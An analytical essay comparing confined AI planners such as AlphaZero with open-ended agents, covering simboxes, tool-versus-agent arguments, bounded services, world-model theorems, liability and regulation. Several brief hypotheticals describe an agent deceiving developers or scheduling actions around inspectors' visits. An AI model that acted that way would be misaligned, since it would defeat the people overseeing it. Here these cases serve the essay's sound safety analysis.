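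2. It can't acquire new desires in the same way. They have to come from desires it already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A general agent needs what they call productive desires, which can direct behaviour across many contexts.
4. Productive desires can't be derived from unproductive ones, so a program without them can't become a general agent by improving itself.

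A Go program might learn that a certain corner formation is weak and so adopt a new goal, such as attacking that corner. This goal comes from the goal of winning at Go and has no use outside the game. However much more the program learned about Go, it would not develop a goal of controlling the computer it runs on.

The argument is persuasive about AlphaZero, but it does not rule out the memory story. Training selects some behaviours over others, as natural selection does, so it could count as an outside influence. In that story, it would produce one narrow habit, which is far from general agency. Jebari and Lundborg also accept that people could create a general agent on purpose, and they note that they have examined only one of several routes to superintelligence. Their conclusion gives no assurance of safety if developers connect the planner to a broader model.

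*Chess bots do not have goals* (2026) goes further and denies that a chess program is trying to win. After training, the program receives no reward for winning, and it doesn't look for more games to win or try to frustrate human opponents. This fits a program that searches only the formal game. The post also claims that the bot doesn't know the boards it sees come from the same game. That claim is too strong for AlphaZero, whose network receives several recent positions along with the current one.

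AlphaZero's search chooses moves by how likely they are to lead to a win, and in that sense it has a goal inside the formal game. How far that goal extends matters more than whether "goal" is the right word. The post also describes the behaviour of a finished program, whereas side effects can shape a program only during training, when winning changes it.

### Hiding the outside world from an agent that learns

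Developers might hope to confine planners for real tasks in the same way. One commenter under Shah's post thought it should be easy to build agents that optimise only within a given ontology, meaning the set of things the agent can represent. Another doubted that specifying the right ontology was any easier than specifying the right objective, and gave the example of a machine that has to maximise the number of diamonds in the physical universe. A third replied that chess is different because programmers hard-code an imaginary universe for it, which isn't feasible for the diamond task.

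The third commenter's point explains why confinement works in Go but is hard to extend. Programmers can write down all the rules of Go, but a program that has to find or make diamonds needs to know about rocks, machines and probably people. If it learns about these from data, programmers no longer decide what it can represent.

In *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes letting agents learn freely inside a simulated world, which he calls a simbox. The agents would have no information about the outside world and no reason to think they were computer programs. Developers could watch how the agents treated one another and decide which designs to trust.

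Cannell's approach gives up the narrow task model and relies on controlling the training data. For example, a Go-playing agent could be trained in a simulated village where people play for prizes. Unlike AlphaZero, it could represent its opponents, and it might learn to win by hiding their lamps. But it couldn't plan to deceive its developers as long as it didn't know they existed.

This protection is easy to lose. To keep it, developers couldn't start from an ordinary language model, because its training text describes computers, simulations and AI companies. SIMA 2, for example, acts in simulated worlds but is built on a Gemini model that has already learned about the real one. Even an agent trained from scratch might work out from glitches that its world is artificial.

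A simbox also protects people only while the agent stays inside it. A Go program can be useful for years without learning about anything except Go, but an agent from the simulated village would have to learn about the real world before it could do much work there, and might then behave differently. The simbox is therefore better suited to testing agents than to confining them permanently.

### Who carries out the plan?

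A move recommended by a Go planner has no effect until someone or something plays it. If a player copies a move that nobody understands, the worst result is a lost game. Planners for other tasks may recommend actions with much larger consequences, so developers might require a person to carry them out.

Having a person carry out the plan helps only if that person can judge it. Someone who follows instructions without understanding them will carry out a bad plan just as the machine would. A person who understands the plan can reject it if it is bad, but then the protection comes from the review, and letting the machine carry out the approved plan would make little difference.

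The tournament in the table shows how a new use can create a new risk without any change to the program. Strong human players often choose the same moves as a Go program, so organisers who treat close agreement as proof of cheating may punish an honest player, even though the program only evaluated positions.

### Harm from effects the model omits

Go makes confinement look safer than it is elsewhere, because moves in Go affect almost nothing outside the game. In most practical tasks, a plan has effects that the task model leaves out, so it can do harm even if the planner meets all five conditions.

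A hypothetical planner runs a farm's water pump for one night. It has to move 600 cubic metres of water from a stream into a tank within six hours, at the lowest cost. The pump can move up to 300 cubic metres an hour and uses half a kilowatt-hour of electricity for each cubic metre. Electricity costs £0.10 per kilowatt-hour for two of the hours and £0.20 for the other four. The task model represents all of this exactly, but it doesn't include the stream. The stream carries 350 cubic metres an hour, and its fish need a flow of at least 200.

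| Plan | Cost | Lowest flow left in the stream, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 300 cubic metres an hour for the two cheap hours | £30 | 50 cubic metres |
| Pump 100 cubic metres an hour for all six hours | £50 | 250 cubic metres |
| Pump 150 cubic metres an hour for the two cheap hours and two others | £45 | 200 cubic metres |

The planner chooses the first plan, which is the best one in its model, and the fish die. Neither a longer search nor a more accurate price forecast would change that choice. The planner has no representation of the fish, so it can't have intended to harm them.

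The cheapest plan drains the stream because it takes all the water in two hours. A farmer who pumped at a steady rate out of habit would have paid £20 more and left enough water. Because the model has no penalty for reducing the stream's flow, the search will choose a plan that saves a penny on electricity however much it reduces that flow.

Shah makes a related point about utility functions that are slightly wrong. If the function wrongly rates as good one history in which somebody stubs a toe, the error does little harm. Errors about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, are the dangerous ones. Similarly, an error about one minute of the night in a pump model will rarely matter, but leaving out the stream makes its evaluation of every plan wrong.

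Once somebody notices the problem, engineers can add a rule that at least 200 cubic metres an hour must stay in the stream. The planner will then choose the third plan, which costs £15 more than the first, or another at the same cost as the third. Confinement makes this correction easier because the planner's model contains no engineers, so it can't anticipate the new rule or try to prevent it.

A planner with broad knowledge of the world might have known from the start that fish need water, and also when the inspectors visit. The confined planner can't exploit that knowledge, but it depends on people to notice what its model leaves out. If they notice only after the first night, the correction comes too late to save the fish, so engineers should look for missing effects before they let the planner control the pump.

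## Can confined planners hold their place against open-ended systems?

The pump planner's model left out the stream. An open-ended agent might have asked about the fish before the first night and then run the same planner with a limit on the stream's flow, which would give a farmer a good reason to buy the agent instead.

### An agent that calls the planner

The strongest argument against confined planners has three steps:

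1. A confined planner is a program, and an open-ended agent can run programs.
2. If the planner can solve a problem, the agent can hand the problem over and return the planner's answer, so it can do at least as well.
3. If the problem is outside the planner's model, or somebody has posed it badly, the agent can still try something else.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives a general version of this argument, which he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only provide information, so the best agent will match or beat the best system that can only provide information. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

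That condition is important because the argument concerns what an agent could do, which may differ from the performance customers pay for. The agent has to translate the farmer's request into the planner's terms, and it may enter the tank's size in the wrong units. It also has to report the planner's answer accurately.

This has already been tested in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a chess program. A person can always copy the program's move, so by the argument above the pair should never be weaker than the program alone. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

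Gwern tells this story to show why people get removed from the loop, but it also shows that an open-ended partner can make a strong planner worse. A sensible agent would avoid this by starting the planner and leaving it alone. A weaker version of the argument therefore still holds, which is that a reliable enough agent loses little by having the planner available and sometimes gains a lot.

Fixed simulators can stay useful as tools for a general agent, but the combined system no longer meets the conditions for confinement. In AlphaProof Nexus, for example, AlphaProof became one of the tools that a general model could call. A planner used this way is still confined, but the agent chooses which problem to give it, how to score the plans and what to do with the result. The farm's agent could lower the limit on the stream's flow, or schedule the pumping around the inspectors' visits.

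### Cost, speed, auditing and misuse

Confined planners may still be cheaper. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a self-published paper (Case and Danger, 2026), describes AlexNot, a system with no neural networks. It solves the grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark by searching for a short program that explains the examples. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. The top three entries from 2025 scored about the same at more than 5,000 times the cost, though they faced private puzzles.

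A score of 13% is still low, and few customers would accept it to save a fraction of a cent. Case and Danger conclude that symbolic and neural approaches work better together than either does alone, and they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. Their combination of AlexNot with the previous year's best neural entry scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

A confined planner has a clearer advantage when decisions must be made quickly. Suppose the planner takes a tenth of a second, and a language model takes ten seconds to write the request and read the reply. That delay is harmless for a pump that needs one plan a night, but it would make every decision about a hundred times slower for a program that trades shares.

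An agent can avoid the delay by writing a short program that connects the planner directly to the market or the pump. The agent would then act as an engineer, and the result would still be a confined planner. This may be the most promising future for confined planners, since open-ended agents would make them cheaper to build. The safety of this approach would depend on people reviewing the finished program and on the agent having no further access to it.

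Confined planners are also easier to audit, up to a point. An inspector can read the pump planner's list of states and actions and confirm that it has no way to send an email. The inspector can't do this for an agent that writes its own commands. But the inspector can't tell from a list of possible actions why a planner chose one of them, and a value function like AlphaZero's is as hard to read as any other neural network. AlexNot avoids this problem because people can read all of its reasoning.

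Confinement also limits misuse to the planner's task. A criminal who steals the pump planner can waste water and damage a stream, but can't use it for help with fraud or hacking, as they could with a general agent. This protection helps most when the task is harmless, since a narrow planner that plans routes for armed drones can still be dangerous.

### Tools against agents

Gwern's essay was a reply to a 2011 suggestion by Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Gwern calls such systems Tool AIs and argues that they will lose to agents for two reasons.

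The economic reason is that people slow the system down. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. People also want results more than advice, as when a driver wants to arrive or an investor wants a profit. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise observes that companies are making their systems more agentic because users want this.

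Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose its own data will pick the most informative examples, and one that can decide how long to think will spend more time on hard problems. For instance, medical researchers who adjust a trial as results arrive can often reach a conclusion with fewer patients than a fixed design needs.

Both arguments apply less well to confined planners than to Tool AIs, which may model the whole world but leave people to act. A confined planner models one task but may act without approval, as the pump planner did, so waiting for people need not slow it down. AlphaZero also has much of the freedom that Gwern thinks improves learning, because it creates its own training data. But it can't look for information outside the game. Doing so would not help it much in chess but would be essential in most jobs.

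The difference also affects the safety argument in the post *Tools want to become agents*, in which someone asks a Tool AI for the best realistic plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources and may be better at the work than anyone else, so the best plan could be to let the AI do it. A planner with broad knowledge could find that plan, but the pump planner couldn't, because its model contains a pump, a tank and a price list, not the planner itself.

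Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the commercial pressure to remain.

### Bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether highly capable AI has to be a single agent. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services can develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding without any one system that pursues goals across all of them. In a talk transcribed as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explains that "comprehensive" is meant to fill the role that "general" has in "artificial general intelligence".

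This partly answers the tool-calling argument. A customer who needs a translation and a pump schedule can get them from two separate systems. If each service is cheap and reliable, an agent that combines them must be useful enough to justify its extra cost.

The difficulty is deciding who combines the separate services. A family moving to another country could use different services to find flights, translate a lease and compare schools. Someone still has to notice that the lease begins a week before the flight, and that the best school requires an address in its district. If the family does this work, the services remain bounded, but the family may be willing to pay for an agent that does it instead. That agent would need broad knowledge and access to every service.

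Drexler doesn't deny that people will build such agents. He calls them useful products in the talk, and he writes in a later passage, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated". His proposal therefore shows that society could get a great deal from bounded systems, but not that customers will prefer them. Many of the services he proposes would also be learned models with wide knowledge of their subject, so a bounded service doesn't have to be a confined planner.

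### STEM AI and two kinds of competitiveness

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two criteria. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. He notes that doing nothing is also quite safe, and he includes both criteria because a safe system that nobody uses doesn't reduce the danger from the systems people use instead.

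STEM AI, one of the 11 proposals, would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that little in its training would lead it to learn about people. Its scope falls between that of a Go program and that of a general agent, because it would cover many subjects but leave out people, the most sensitive one.

The record in mathematics is discouraging for STEM AI on Hubinger's first criterion, because specialised provers no longer consistently outperform general language models. The general models learned to reason from text of every kind, and a team that trained only on technical text would lose most of that material. It might also have to remove traces of people from what remained, since scientific papers mention their authors, funding and disputes. This doesn't prove that a new technical model would be weak, since the comparison is partly with older provers.

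Whether a STEM AI meets the second criterion depends on the job. It could be valuable for designing batteries or proving theorems, but it would be a poor office assistant, since much of that job is predicting what colleagues and clients will do. A company that could afford to develop only one system would probably choose one that could do both kinds of work.

Hubinger raises a related problem with a different proposal, to train agents in a simulated environment that rewards cooperation and honesty. The environment has to reward every skill developers want, and he thinks building one that covers all the jobs people have in mind could be quite difficult. Training in an environment that is hard to simulate could also cost much more than training a language model on text.

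### Does a general agent need a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a general agent must contain a model of the world, so developers cannot avoid these trade-offs by leaving the model out.

Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and then chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the store room and then returning with a box, or a choice between sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent: for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. The theorem also assumes that:

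- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the rules of the environment don't change over time;
- the agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random.

An outsider can then work out the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching its choices. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the outsider's estimate, then

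|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that force the agent to reveal what it expects. Suppose a robot slips on a certain ramp 30% of the time. It must choose between pressing a red button and then slipping on at most k of the next 20 climbs, or pressing a blue button and then slipping on more than k. The buttons only record the choice. A perfect robot will press blue when k is 5 or less and red when k is 6 or more, because 6 is the smallest k for which at most k slips is more likely than not. The switch at 6 out of 20 matches the 30% slip rate. To choose correctly every time, the robot must have this information somewhere in its program.

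The table gives the largest possible error for an agent with a failure rate of 10%.

| True probability of the event | Goals up to 101 steps deep | Goals up to 1,001 steps deep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.0015 |

An agent's estimate of a common event's probability is quite close, but for a rare event the possible error can be larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen. An agent can therefore be generally competent and still have learned nothing about the rare accidents that matter most for safety.

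Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no world model. They tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. His version allows agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and it allows environments that the agent can't fully see. He points out that goals in those environments still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. The agent also has unlimited time, and he warns that the result might be false if speed counted.

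The theorem doesn't affect confined planners, because a planner that searches hand-written rules already has a world model, and the outsider's questions would only recover those rules. The theorem matters when developers want an agent to handle many long tasks in a setting where nobody can write the rules down. The agent must then learn its model from data, whether or not its designers gave it a component called a world model. So developers can't build an assistant that handles all kinds of office work without it also learning about the people in the office.

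The proof also applies to Drexler's services, because it depends only on behaviour. If a collection of services and its coordinator can achieve a wide range of goals, the system as a whole contains a model of its surroundings, even if no single service does. When people coordinate the services, part of that model is in their heads, which may be the safest place for it.

Some of the theorem's remaining assumptions don't hold in the real world. A robot that drops a glass can't return to the state where the glass was whole, and the rules of an office change when a new manager arrives. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show whether the agent uses the information to plan.

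### From closed problems to open ones

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, call the period of AlphaZero the era of simulation. Programs mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II by practising in simulators. Silver and Sutton argue that this approach didn't produce general agents because it did not carry over from closed problems, each with one precisely defined reward, to open-ended problems with many rewards that are hard to define.

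Language models then offered the breadth that game programs lacked, because human writing contains examples of so many tasks. According to Silver and Sutton, the change made systems less able to discover new knowledge for themselves. AlphaZero found new strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play, while a system that imitates people has trouble going beyond what they know.

Their proposed solution is for agents to learn from long streams of experience in the real world. A health assistant, for example, could follow a person's sleep and heart rate for months and take its reward from those measurements. It would use a learned world model to predict how the person would respond to a suggestion, and correct that model whenever a prediction failed. One of their examples of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated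 a hundred million more by working with a proof assistant.

AlphaProof's experience came from an exact system, however, so it is better evidence for learning by trial and error than for learning in the open world. Silver and Sutton also mention programs trained in simulation to manage the cooling of data centres, a practical task with a clear measure of success. The boundary they describe is real but depends on the task, and engineers can cross it when the goal is a measurable quantity.

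Both men have started companies based on these ideas, so they have a commercial interest in them. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, valued at $5 billion, plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* puts learned world models at the core of the plan, so it is not a return to the fixed simulator. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, starts from what he calls the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises this as the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that approximations of it need constant updating. A hard-coded task model takes the opposite approach, since its safety depends on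 the model staying as people wrote it.

### When would a company still choose confinement?

A company may prefer the weaker system if the stronger one occasionally makes a very expensive mistake. Suppose a chemical plant can run its valves with a confined planner or with an agent that calls it. The agent improves the average decision by £5, because it knows things the planner doesn't, but once in 1,000 decisions it does something badly wrong. It is worth having only if the gains outweigh the losses:

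0.999 × £5 > 0.001 × L

where L is the cost of a mistake. The two sides are equal when L is £4,995. If a mistake costs £20,000, the planner is the better choice, as long as the planner doesn't have a costly blind spot of its own.

But that result assumes the plant pays for the damage. If most of the harm falls on its neighbours and the plant pays only £4,000, the agent again looks profitable. Liability law can therefore keep a confined planner in use by making the plant pay the full cost. This works only while agents remain unreliable. If a better agent makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, it becomes worth having for any L below £49,995, even with full liability.

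Confined planners are likely to last longest where mistakes have serious consequences and the task rarely changes, as in railway signalling. When a task changes often, its model needs frequent corrections, and each correction is a reason to bring in an agent. Customers in fields like signalling also have to convince an inspector, and a short list of possible actions is easier to defend than a good average record.

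### Rules that favour narrow systems

Governments could also restrict open-ended systems directly. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that nobody should build systems with all three until they are provably under control. A Go program is highly capable and chooses its own moves, but it isn't general, so it would be permitted. Aguirre's proposals include tracking AI developers' computing power, capping it by law and through the hardware itself, and imposing strict liability on developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems, so that an injured person wouldn't have to prove the developer was careless.

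Keep The Future Human claims that Tool AI can provide almost everything people want. The strongest support comes from systems like GraphCast, which only forecasts the weather and does it very well. But GraphCast is a learned model, so a policy that favours narrow systems would help it as much as it would help a planner with hand-written rules. Such a policy would protect narrow systems in general more than confined planners in particular.

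The European Union's AI Act already places some duties on makers of general-purpose models that makers of narrow systems don't have. It also regulates narrow systems heavily when they serve a high-risk purpose, such as running critical infrastructure. Confined planners have their best chance in those high-risk uses, so the law could favor either kind of system.

Enforcement is difficult because a rule would have to distinguish between ways of using software as well as between kinds of software. A developer can sell a planner and a language model as separate products, and a customer can connect them in an afternoon. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* warns that once people know how to build safe systems from tools, they can probably use the same methods to build unsafe agents. A cap on computing power would catch the training of a very large new model, but not the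 conversion of an existing one into an agent. If the developer has already published the model for anyone to download, regulators may have no company to inspect.

The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but doubts that this would work because people will build agents anyway. It then considers the reverse policy of speeding up work on agents so that they arrive while the planning tools available to them are still weak. That policy would be reckless if the restrictions could hold, but it points to a weakness in favouring tools, which is that better tools also make any later agent more capable.

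The restrictions would also have drawbacks. A country that limited general agents would lose whatever they can do that narrow systems can't, and its companies would compete with foreign ones that had no such limit. Aguirre replies that turning away from general AI need not weaken national security. His case is strongest if the main powers agree to the same limits and can check each other's computing centres. Without such an agreement, each government would have to choose, like the farmer, between a planner it can inspect and an agent that does more.
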